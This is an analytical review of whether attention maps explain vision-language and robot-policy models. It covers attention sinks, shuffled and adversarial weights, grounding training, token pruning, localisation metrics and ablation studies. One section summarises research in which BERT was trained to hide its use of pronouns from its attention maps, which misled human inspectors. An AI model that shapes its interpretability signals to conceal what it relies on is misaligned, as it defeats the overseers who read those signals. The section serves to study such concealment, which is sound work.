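For a sequence of *n* tokens, the head has *n* weights for each query. If the value vectors have *d* components, the output gives at most *d* equations for these weights, and the requirement that they add up to 1 gives one more. When *n* is greater than *d* + 1, there are more unknowns than equations. Softmax weights are all positive, so they can be changed slightly in a way that still satisfies the equations without making any of them negative. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore produce the same output.

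The smallest case has three tokens whose values are single numbers: 2 for the butter, 1 for the basket and 0 for the table. The weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 give 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.2. The butter is brightest on the first map and the basket on the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

The problem does not arise for short sentences in BERT, whose value vectors have 64 components, but it is hard to avoid with image tokens. With 256 patches and value vectors of 128 components, a common size, there are at least 127 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

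This is weaker than it may sound. The heatmap still records the weights that the network really computed, and the proof does not establish that the network could have computed the others. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the weights have to come from queries and keys, so the length of the key vectors also limits which weights are possible. What the proof does rule out is the inference that the output required a high weight on the butter. (Researchers have also trained networks to produce alternative weights, which is a more practical test.)

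As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In BERT, effective attention differed more from the raw weights as sentences grew longer, and it lacked their high attention on separator tokens in the middle layers. However, effective attention can be negative, so its values are not shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction for this reason.

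### Visual attention sinks

The separator tokens in BERT are attention sinks, and images have them too. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes them in LLaVA-1.5-7B and other vision-language models. A few image patches stayed bright on the attention map for every word examined, although they were unrelated to it.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vectors for these patches have extremely large values at positions 1415 and 2533, as does the vector for the token that opens every text. Kang and colleagues divide the larger of these two values by the root mean square of the whole vector and call the token a sink if the result is at least 20.

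They then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks. The model's accuracy on questions about which objects were in a picture hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random patches lowered it considerably. This is good evidence that the sinks contributed little, but the comparison is not quite fair. The researchers chose new random patches at every layer, while the sinks stayed mostly the same, so the random blocking affected more of the image. They also note that blocking attention puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

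In one set of photographs, about 90.5% of the sinks lay in the background, compared with 82.9% of all patches. A bright patch in the background may therefore be a sink, but sinks can also lie on objects.

Kang and colleagues next moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including those in the text, to the other image patches in proportion to their existing weights. When they did this in selected heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 50.0 to 53.7 on questions that blind people had asked about their photographs, and from 62.0 to 63.5 on a test of reasoning about scenes. For the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, the second score rose only from 64.5 to 64.7. When they did the same in every head, LLaVA could no longer produce answers and scored zero. A likely reason is that sinks let a head add almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. A head's weights must add up to 1, but its output can still be small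 if most of the weight is on a token with a very short value vector. Moving that weight elsewhere makes the output larger, even when it isn't useful.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) revises parts of this account after examining ten models from four families. At the layer where sinks were strongest in Qwen3-VL-8B, about four of roughly 3,300 image tokens received 66% of the image attention. The size of a token's vector identified sinks in only some families, but the direction of its key identified them in all four. A sink's key points in roughly the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text, so queries that match one also match the other. When eight random image tokens were given the text sink's key, they received more than 90% of the image attention.

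They also removed the sinks by editing their keys. In four models, the attention went back to the text sink instead of spreading over the image, and accuracy shifted by at most three points. Before the edit, the brightest patch never lay on the object the question asked about; afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The object had gained no attention and became brightest only because the sinks had lost theirs. The heatmap had looked wrong and now looked right, though the model behaved almost exactly as before. Forcing the freed attention onto the image did not make answers more accurate, which casts some doubt on how widely the gains that Kang and colleagues reported apply.

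Some patches that look like sinks carry information. Most layers of Gemma-4 can attend only to nearby tokens, which often puts the text sink out of reach, and a few image tokens take its place. These tokens have value vectors of ordinary length, and removing them changed the model's output. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the language model largely ignores sink tokens from the vision encoder and has its own sinks, which are nearly identical from one image to the next.

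Zheng and colleagues looked for attention sinks in a version of π0.5 trained on simulated household tasks. In one early layer, the first token in the sequence received 78% of the action tokens' attention, while all the image tokens together received 1.2%. The first token's value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with a median of 12.5 for image tokens. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector reduces the ratio between the first token and the image tokens from 65:1 to roughly 4:1.

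By either measure, the opening token should matter little for any particular scene. As expected, replacing its value vector with one from another scene left the number of successes at 107 out of 250. But setting the vector to zero raised successes to 140, though in a second run the gain was only 6 percentage points. So a short vector that contains almost nothing about the scene still affected how well the robot performed.

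The same experiments also provide an opposite example, in which tokens that received extra attention had less effect on success. π0.5 plans 50 movements at a time, each with its own token, and the first and last tokens attract extra attention because of their positions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the value vectors of these two tokens with those from another scene, success fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. Doing the same to the third and fourth tokens, which don't attract this extra attention, reduced it by 28 points. Part of the difference may be because the robot carries out only the first five movements before planning again, so it never performs the last one.

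### Layers, heads, averages and colour scales

Sinks and mixing vary with depth, so what a heatmap appears to show can depend on the choice of layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that the brightest patch lay on the object in question in 80% of images at the best layer and in none at the layer with the strongest sinks. *SAGE* (2026) reports that early and final layers of a vision-language model highlight nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while the regions highlighted by middle layers change with the prompt.

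*ScaffoldNav* (2026), which presents an agent that follows directions through buildings, shows why the details matter. It takes its maps from the last layer, averages them over heads, and rescales the attention on the image to add up to 1. The findings in *SAGE* would make the last layer a poor choice, but the agent uses Qwen3-VL-4B, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that sinks in that model fade in the last layer. *ScaffoldNav* at least states its choices, so readers can consider whether the last layer was suitable.

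Rescaling an attention map hides how much attention the image receives in total. The action tokens in π0.5 that give 1.2% of their attention to the image in one layer would produce as bright a map as tokens that give it 60%.

The order of rescaling and averaging also matters. Suppose one head puts 60% of its attention on the image, including 3 points on the butter, while another puts only 2% on the image, including 1.8 points on the butter. Averaging the heads first and then rescaling gives the butter about 8% of the image attention. Rescaling each head first gives the butter shares of 5% and 90%, which average to about 48%. Both procedures are reasonable, and a caption that mentions only "average attention" could describe either.

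A single sink can also make the other patches hard to tell apart by colour. If a sink has a weight of 0.30, the butter 0.03 and every other patch less than 0.003, a scale that runs up to 0.30 makes the butter almost as dark as the table. Ending the scale at 0.03 makes the butter as bright as the sink, although the butter's weight is a tenth of the sink's. Zheng and colleagues cap the scale this way in one figure to keep the opening token from darkening everything else, and they say so in the caption. When a figure compares two policies, both maps need the same scale, or the same colour will stand for different weights.

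## Experiments that change the attention weights

If an attention map shows why a model produced its output, changing the attention weights should change the output. Researchers tested this in 2019 on networks that classify text, and the results started a debate about whether attention explains a model's output. In later experiments, researchers shifted attention towards the part of an image thought to be relevant and measured whether the model performed better.

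The networks in the early debate were much simpler than a robot policy. A typical one processed a film review with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that goes through the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer gave each word a weight, and a classifier used the weighted sum of the vectors to predict whether the review was positive. Each text had one set of weights, so a single heatmap could show all of them.

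### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to compare this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other, called leave-one-out, used the change in the prediction after they deleted the word. With the BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset, and the average correlation between attention and leave-one-out was 0.05 to 0.44. When they replaced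 the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

These low correlations are partly due to noise. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their order is mostly random, but Kendall's τ counts them as heavily as the important ones. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed much better with each other than with attention, despite the same noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a more basic objection by Neely and colleagues, that agreement with another method is evidence of faithfulness only if that method is itself nearly perfect. They also found little agreement among a range of methods.

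Changing the weights avoids this problem because it doesn't require a second measure of importance. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one negative review, the heatmap highlighted the word "waste", and the network's output was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed this output by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output. In many texts, the alternative weights were close to the maximum possible distance from the originals.

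The exception was a network that detected diabetes from hospital records. Shuffling the attention weights considerably changed its predictions for patients it had classified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are very strong evidence of diabetes, so moving weight away from them changes the prediction.

In the other cases the likely reason is mixing. A BiLSTM's vector for one word can contain information from the entire text. If all the vectors in a text are close to the same vector *h*, the weighted sum is

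$$\sum_j w_j h_j \approx h \sum_j w_j = h$$

for any weights that add up to 1, and shuffling them can't change much. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Mohankumar and colleagues that supports this. They found that a recurrent network's vectors were very similar to one another, and that when they trained a network to make them more diverse, removing highly weighted words changed its decisions more easily.

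### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked more narrowly whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer. Their networks sorted texts into five or ten classes. They set one weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without the scaling, the summed vector would have shrunk to a size that never occurred in training. Most of their single-weight results come from a design whose last attention layer weights whole sentences.

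For questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted topic 9.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence. Serrano and Smith suggest that the prediction usually stayed the same partly because several sentences in a question about sport, for example, may each be enough to identify the topic. Similarly, if the butter in a robot's camera image covers eight patches, removing the one with the highest weight may change nothing, even if the policy depends entirely on seeing the butter.

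They therefore also removed weights one after another until the predicted class changed. Starting with the highest weights usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in ten of the 16 networks that mixed information between words, ordering by gradient took fewer removals than ordering by attention for more than half of the texts. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results, and together the two studies suggest that much of the problem came from the BiLSTM rather than from attention itself.

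### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights in isolation. In a trained network, these weights come from parameters trained together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, without showing that any one network would produce the alternatives. This gave them a great deal of freedom in choosing weights, since an average film review has 179 words and the classifier's output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an alternative explanation doesn't make the original one false.

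Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to give every word the same weight and see whether performance fell, as measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the diabetes dataset the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but on one of the two news datasets it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both news datasets on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

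They then trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied by chance. The weights were quite stable for one set of film reviews, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found were less remarkable.

In another test, a simpler network that processed each word separately used the attention weights from the trained BiLSTM. If those weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights.

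Finally, they trained a whole network to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On the longer film reviews, this network's F1 score was 0.905, almost the same as the original's 0.902, and its weights were on average 0.615 away from the original's, out of a maximum of 0.69. But the simpler network scored only 0.700 with these new weights, worse than the 0.863 it scored with equal weights and the 0.905 it scored with the original ones.

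The simpler network's results are good evidence that ordinary training gives high weights to words that are useful for the task, but they don't show that the original network depended on those words. A robot policy's attention could help a second system find the butter even if the robot relied on memory. The network trained to produce different weights also supports Jain and Wallace's main point, since two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different heatmaps. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention, though they thought the earlier results were exaggerated.

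Bastings and Filippova mention a stronger version of the objection to changing weights in isolation, from Grimsley and colleagues, who argued that a causal explanation requires changing one variable while keeping all the others the same, which is impossible for attention in a deep network. This requirement seems too strict, because an experimenter can overwrite the weights in one layer and leave everything before it untouched. Any later changes are the effect the experiment is supposed to measure. The more serious difficulty is that the new weights may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so its response may not show how it normally works.

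### Networks trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easily someone could produce a misleading heatmap on purpose. They chose words that a network needed for its task, such as "he" and "she", and penalised it during training for attending to them. If *a* is the total attention on these words, the penalty is

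$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

where λ sets its strength. With λ at 1, putting 90% of the attention on the words costs about 2.3, and putting 10% on them costs about 0.1.

The clearest result comes from a task of deciding whether a biography was about a man or a woman, where pronouns alone determined the right answer. With ordinary training, BERT, a transformer, put 80.8% of its attention on the pronouns and scored 100%. After training with the penalty, it put less than 0.001% of its attention on them and still scored 99.9%. It must still have been using the pronouns, because a version trained on biographies without them scored only 72.8%.

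Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that simpler networks could still use the information. A BiLSTM could copy it into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly. A network that could not copy information between words fell to about 50%, because it had relied on the reverse of an attention sink, making the pronouns' vectors much longer so that even a tiny weight would pass on enough information.

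They also showed maps to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced the network's prediction of a person's profession. With ordinary maps, the students answered yes for 66% of the predictions. With manipulated maps, they never answered yes, although the network that produced those maps also relied on gender. Three people are too few to estimate how often such maps would mislead readers, but their answers were almost unanimous.

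Robot engineers have little reason to train a policy this way, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary attention maps are misleading. But it does show that a patch that is dark on the map isn't necessarily unused.

### Transformers and robot policies

Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention to find out which inputs mattered. Researchers were already checking attention against gradients, so they could have used the gradients directly. Computing gradients takes only about one line of code, so convenience, the usual defence of attention, is a weak reason to prefer it. For a robot, one could also take the gradient of the arm's sideways movement alone to get a map for that part of the action. Bastings and Filippova still consider attention worth studying for other purposes, such as finding out what individual heads do.

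They also pointed out that text classification may have been a poor choice for the debate. Vashishth and colleagues had argued that attention matters much less there than in tasks with two sequences, such as translation. Pruthi and colleagues' translation experiments support this. Making the attention weights equal lowered their network's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 24.4 to 18.5. A VLA is more like the translation network in this respect, because its action tokens have to get their information about the scene through attention.

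The numbers from the BiLSTM experiments don't apply to VLAs. A BiLSTM classifier has one set of attention weights, while π0.5 has 144 heads and residual connections that carry forward information from earlier layers. If shuffling one head's weights didn't change how the arm moved, the other 143 heads could have compensated. Image tokens in a transformer may also remain more distinct than a BiLSTM's word vectors, judging by how well Brunner and colleagues could recover the original words from BERT. If so, shuffling all the weights at once would probably disrupt a VLA's output more than it disrupted the BiLSTMs' output in 2019.

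Robots also differ from classifiers in their output, because a robot's movement can change by a few millimetres, while a classifier's decision changes only when the evidence crosses a threshold. Serrano and Smith warned that their test would be too coarse for tasks in which almost any change alters the output. With a robot, the experimenter has to decide how large a change counts, for instance by counting only changes that send the gripper to another object.

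The deception experiment does carry over directly, since BERT is a transformer. So does the more general finding that a map can change greatly while the output hardly changes, as happened when Zhang, Martin and colleagues removed the attention sinks from current vision-language models. Outputs can also differ greatly while attention stays nearly the same. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a certain word, in cases where it was especially likely to use it anyway. The word's share of attention was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it.

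### Training a model to look in the right place

If a model fails because it attends to the wrong place, making it attend to the right place should help. Several methods for answering questions about photographs seemed to confirm this. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examines two of them, HINT and SCR. Both use information from people about which regions matter to a question, and train the network to make its answer more sensitive to those regions. They do this with gradients rather than attention weights, but the reasoning is the same.

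The test was VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. A network that has learned to guess the usual answer without looking at the photograph will therefore do badly. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions, by reversing the human importance scores, and with random ones:

| Training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
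| No extra training | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The improvement of eight or nine points had almost nothing to do with which regions the network attended to, since differences between the kinds of region were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training helps by making the network rely less on the usual answers. Consistent with this, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. They then tried a much cruder method that used no regions. Alongside the normal training, they trained the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, and it reached up to 48.9% on the test questions.

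Training on the relevant regions made the network somewhat better grounded by the paper's measure, which is the share of correct answers for which the most influential region is among the three most relevant. That share was still only 30% with HINT and 20% with SCR. Grounding and accuracy thus improved together, and without the comparison to training on irrelevant and random regions, it would have been natural to attribute the higher accuracy to better grounding.

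A robot policy could improve for a similar reason. Suppose engineers add a training objective that pulls attention towards the butter, and the robot then finds it more often. The objective may only have weakened the robot's habit of reaching for the butter's usual place, in which case pulling attention towards the basket might have worked just as well.

### Pruning distracting patches in robot policies

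*DTP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes attention in a trained robot policy without further training. Its method, Distracting Token Pruning, first uses attention from the instruction tokens to select an "important region" of the image. (In one policy, the instruction comes before the image and cannot attend to it, so the method compares the tokens' vectors instead.) If any patch outside the region receives more than a set fraction of the highest action attention inside it, the method removes that patch and the policy computes its action again. For example, with a fraction of 0.5 and a highest weight of 0.04 inside the region, the method would remove every outside patch with a weight above 0.02.

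Li and colleagues tested three VLAs on SIMPLER, a benchmark that simulates two real robots, and one of them on LIBERO as well. Average success rose in every set of tasks, though often by only one or two points. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, later used DTP as a comparison for their own method, which changes the policy's internal representations instead of its attention. They tested it with other policies, on SIMPLER and on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions, and the results were mixed:

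| Tested by | Benchmark | Policy | Without DTP | With DTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SIMPLER, WidowX robot | SpatialVLA | 29.2% | 37.5% |
| Li and colleagues | SIMPLER, WidowX robot | Nora | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Li and colleagues | SIMPLER, WidowX robot | UniVLA | 68.7% | 74.0% |
| Li and colleagues | LIBERO, ten long tasks | Nora | 69.6% | 76.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SIMPLER, Google robot | GR00T-N1.5 | 41.0% | 40.0% |
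| Zhao and colleagues | SIMPLER, Google robot | OpenVLA | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | LIBERO-PRO | GR00T-N1.5 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | LIBERO-PRO | π0.5 | 48.2% | 47.7% |

Neither set of results is decisive. The percentages for the WidowX robot are consistent with 24 episodes per task. If so, SpatialVLA's successes rose from 28 to 36 out of 96, which could be due to chance. Li and colleagues chose the layers, the size of the region and the threshold separately for each policy. If they used the test tasks to do so, the gains they report are probably too high. Zhao and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they stood to benefit if DTP did poorly, and DTP may need more careful adjustment for each policy than they gave it.

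Li and colleagues included controls like those that Shrestha and colleagues recommend. When they removed random patches from the whole image, SpatialVLA's success fell from 29.2% to 15.6%. So it matters which patches are removed, provided that the random version removed about as many as DTP does. But success also fell to 17.7% when they removed random patches only from outside the important region. Some patches that the method classes as unimportant were evidently useful to the policy.

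DTP reduces the scores of patches in the corners of the image and smooths the rest before it selects the important region. In another control, which omitted these two steps, SpatialVLA's results were identical to those of the unmodified policy on all four tasks. The improvement therefore depended on the researchers' assumption that important things are rarely in the corners, because the policy's own attention to the instruction was not enough to produce it. The selected region is also large, covering 109 of SpatialVLA's 256 patches, so even a successful result would be weak evidence that attention had to fall on one particular object.

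Li and colleagues also report that unmodified policies attended more to unimportant regions in failed episodes, especially around the middle of the episode. They take this as a sign that misplaced attention causes failure. But failure could also cause the misplaced attention, since a robot's attention may spread in the unusual situation that follows a missed grasp at the object.

### Interpreting a higher success rate

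If pruning reliably improved the robot's performance, that would show that the pruned patches had been affecting its actions. The robot still might not be finding the object by sight after pruning, because pruning could help in other ways.

DTP looks for high attention outside the relevant region, so some of the patches it removes may be attention sinks. Removing a sink shifts its weight to other tokens and changes how much each head contributes. That could improve or harm performance without changing where the policy gets its information. π0.5 succeeded more often when Zheng and colleagues set the value vector of its first token to zero, but this is not evidence that the robot became better at locating objects.

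Pruning could also improve the execution of a memorised movement. Suppose the butter is always at the back left, and the robot goes there from memory but fumbles the grasp in 40 of 100 episodes. If removing a few patches on the basket makes its grip steadier, it might fumble only 25. The map would look cleaner and success would rise from 60% to 75%, but the robot would still go to the back left whether or not the butter was there.

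When Zhao and colleagues changed the objects' starting positions in LIBERO-PRO, GR00T-N1.5 succeeded in 0% of episodes both with and without DTP, and π0.5 went from 9.2% without DTP to 8.0% with it. When they changed the target objects or goals, GR00T-N1.5 fell from 6.0% to 1.8% with DTP, and π0.5 rose from 6.8% to 7.8%. If pruning helped these policies find the named object, it should have helped most under these conditions. However, the tasks are long, and a robot that finds the right object can still fail later, so success rates may not reflect some improvement in where the arm first goes.

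A better experiment would combine these conditions with the controls that Shrestha and colleagues used. The experimenter would correct attention towards the butter in one set of episodes and towards the milk in another, changing the same number of patches and asking for the butter in both. If success rose equally in both sets, attention to the butter could not explain the improvement. If it rose only when the correction favoured the butter, the experimenter could repeat the comparison with the butter in a place where it never appeared in training, and record which object the gripper closed on first.

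## Measuring how much attention falls on the named object

Researchers can calculate how much attention falls on the named object in every test scene, rather than printing a few heatmaps. This is easy in a simulator, which records which pixels belong to the object and can supply a mask, the set of patches that the object covers. Several metrics can turn a map and a mask into a number, and they can rank the same two policies differently. A score also means little without a baseline, such as the score of a map that ignores the object.

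### Four measures and their chance levels

Shi and colleagues use three measures in VLA-Trace. The first is attention mass, the share of image attention inside the mask *M*. If *a* is the attention on patch *j*,

$$\text{Mass}(M) = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

IoU90, short for intersection over union, considers only *H*, the tenth of patches with the highest attention. It divides the number of patches that *H* and the mask share by the number that belong to either of them:

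$$\text{IoU}_{90}(M) = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

The peak-hit rate is the share of maps whose single brightest patch lies inside the mask.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure attention relative to the image average, which is the mass divided by the share of the image that the mask covers. If the butter covers 8 of 256 patches and receives a mass of 0.25, it gets 8 times the image average, because evenly spread attention would give it about 0.03. If a mask of the robot and all the relevant objects covers 40% of the image and receives a mass of 0.55, it gets only 1.4 times the average, so the larger mass is much weaker evidence of localisation.

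The other measures also depend on the size of the mask:

| | Butter (8 patches) | Robot and objects (102 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, if attention is even | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Peak-hit rate, if the peak is random | 3% | 40% |
| IoU90, if the brightest patches are random | about 0.02 | about 0.09 |
| Highest possible IoU90 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The last row follows from the fixed size of *H*, which is 26 patches, about a tenth of the 256. Even if all 8 butter patches are in *H*, the score is only 8/26, or 0.31. An IoU90 of 0.20 for the butter would therefore be about two thirds of the maximum and eight times the chance level, though it looks poor on a scale from 0 to 1.

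Uniform attention and random peaks are lenient baselines, because objects are rarely in random places. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a different way of mapping a vision-language model's answers onto an image, includes a stricter one, the middle of the image. For phrases describing objects in photographs, the average position of the model's attention fell inside the correct box 40.0% of the time, compared with 24.8% for a random point and 40.5% for the middle. Attention therefore looks informative only when compared with a random point. If attention is spread over the whole photograph, its average position will be near the middle whatever the phrase. For a robot policy, the equivalent baseline would be the object's usual position.

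Another useful baseline keeps the image the same and names a different object. In the relocation study by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5's name attention on a moved object was 6.4 times the image average when that object was named and 1.3 times when a different one was. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 1.5 and 1.4, so its attention on the object was above average but hardly depended on the name.

### Attention on robots and objects in π0.5 and OpenVLA

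Shi and colleagues measured action attention while the two policies performed LIBERO's ten long tasks. At each step, they averaged the attention over the action tokens and compared the resulting map with masks from the simulator. The main results use a mask that combines the robot with the relevant objects, except that they also give IoU90 for the objects alone. An appendix gives the remaining figures for the objects:

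| Mask | Measure | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and objects | Mass | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Robot and objects | IoU90 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Robot and objects | Peak-hit rate | 96% | 63% |
| Objects only | Mass | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Objects only | IoU90 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Objects only | Peak-hit rate | 36% | 42% |

OpenVLA's peak-hit rate of 96% includes hits on the robot as well as on relevant objects. Its brightest patch lay on a relevant object 36% of the time, less often than π0.5's, and on the gripper 50% of the time. Which policy seems better grounded therefore depends on whether the robot counts as a relevant region.

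The comparison between the policies may not be entirely fair either, because the study seems to have assigned patches to regions differently for each. For π0.5, the masses on the gripper, the rest of the robot and the objects add up to the combined figure of 0.63. For OpenVLA they add up to 0.70, but the combined figure is 0.59, so some patches must have counted towards more than one region.

Shi and colleagues report that IoU90 was higher for the robot and objects together than for the objects alone. They infer that attention goes to the wider area where the robot and the object interact. However, random attention could produce the same pattern because it also scores higher on a larger mask. In the example above, it would score about 0.09 on the large mask and 0.02 on the small one.

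The tables do not give the masks' areas, so readers cannot calculate the chance levels exactly, but the overlap scores limit how large the combined mask can be. If the mask covers more than a tenth of the image, its IoU90 cannot exceed 0.1 divided by its share of the image, so a score of 0.22 means it covers at most about 45%. If the averages describe a typical frame, π0.5's mass of 0.63 is therefore at least 1.4 times what uniform attention would give. The same calculation gives a ratio of at least 1.2 for OpenVLA. Both policies probably attend to the robot and the objects more than to the rest of the scene.

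Each long task has two parts, such as turning on the stove and then putting a moka pot on it. To see whether attention changed between the parts, Shi and colleagues split every episode in half by number of steps. In the stove task, π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the moka pot, and they report that attention generally shifted as the task progressed.

This resembles tracking, but the instruction stays the same throughout the episode. A policy that had memorised the sequence would also turn to the moka pot after the stove. The gripper also moves to the moka pot at about the same time, so attention may be following the gripper.

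The mask also differs in this comparison, covering the objects in the current part of the task for each half and the objects in both parts for the whole episode. OpenVLA's attention mass on objects was 0.20 in each half but 0.25 for the whole episode. Since the whole episode consists of the two halves, the increase must come from the larger mask.

All the figures above cover only the attention that reaches the image. In a summary of π0.5's layers, the action tokens gave about 19% of their attention to the wrist camera and 9% to the main camera. If the objects' mass of 0.26 refers to the main camera, the objects there received only about 2% of the action tokens' total attention. The text tokens also gave the image a small share, about 28%, and much of the rest went to the opening token, an attention sink.

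### Cutting connections in the same policies

Shi and colleagues did not rely on attention maps alone. They also made attention cuts, which prevent chosen tokens from attending to others. An attention cut adds a very large negative number to the relevant scores before the softmax, so the corresponding weights become zero. The table gives success rates over 200 episodes for each suite, with the cuts applied in every layer:

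| Policy | Connections cut | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Action to image | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Action to instruction | 86.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Action to all text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Between image and text | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 | Between image and text, and action to all text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
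| OpenVLA | None | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Action to image | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenVLA | Action to all text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 clearly needs its action tokens to attend to the image, but they can usually do without direct access to the instruction. OpenVLA sometimes succeeds when its action tokens cannot attend to the image, probably because its text tokens have already gathered visual information. It never succeeds without access to the text. However, that cut also removes the fixed question that surrounds every instruction, so the failures do not show that the instruction itself was essential.

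The last result for π0.5 is the most revealing about grounding. With both cuts in place, neither the image tokens nor the action tokens can access the instruction, so it seems to have no way of influencing the arm. Yet the policy still completed 71.5% of the long tasks. It was likely using a scene shortcut, which means performing the task familiar from the scene regardless of the instruction. Results on LIBERO-Goal support this explanation. Its ten tasks share one scene, and success there was 10.5%, about what a policy would achieve by always doing the same task. In the other suites, the scene is often enough to identify the task.

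A policy using a scene shortcut could still have high attention mass on the correct object, because it would probably attend to whatever it was about to pick up.

The same row of the table also shows why attention cuts need careful interpretation. Cutting the connections between image and text reduced success on the long tasks to zero, but success rose to 71.5% when the action tokens were also stopped from reading the text. Missing information alone cannot explain the drop to zero, since the second setup withheld even more. More likely, the first cut left the text tokens in a state that never occurred in training, and reading them disrupted the action tokens. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures under a cut with failures in ordinary use.

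They also cut connections a few layers at a time. On the long tasks, cutting attention from action to image reduced success most in a narrow range of π0.5's layers, to as little as 4%. Attention between action and image was also strongest near that range, at layer 14. Averaging the map over all layers would dilute this peak.

### Erasing objects and editing instructions

To find out which parts of the image mattered, Shi and colleagues erased regions from the camera images before the policy received them. They filled each region with the background colour, black, or a coarse mosaic. Filling with the background colour removes the most information, because a black shape still shows where the object is.

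Filling in the relevant objects with the background colour lowered π0.5's average success rate across the four suites by 76 percentage points and OpenVLA's by 48. Erasing the whole robot hurt OpenVLA even more, and it succeeded in almost no episodes. This fits the attention maps, in which OpenVLA's brightest patch was often on the robot.

Attention mass matches the results less well for π0.5. On the long tasks, the gripper and the rest of the robot received nearly the same mass, 0.18 and 0.19. But π0.5's success fell from 75% to 8% when the researchers erased the gripper, and only to 53% when they erased the rest of the robot. IoU90 reflects this difference better, at 0.24 for the gripper and 0.11 for the rest. The method of erasing also matters, since success was still 53% when they painted the gripper black.

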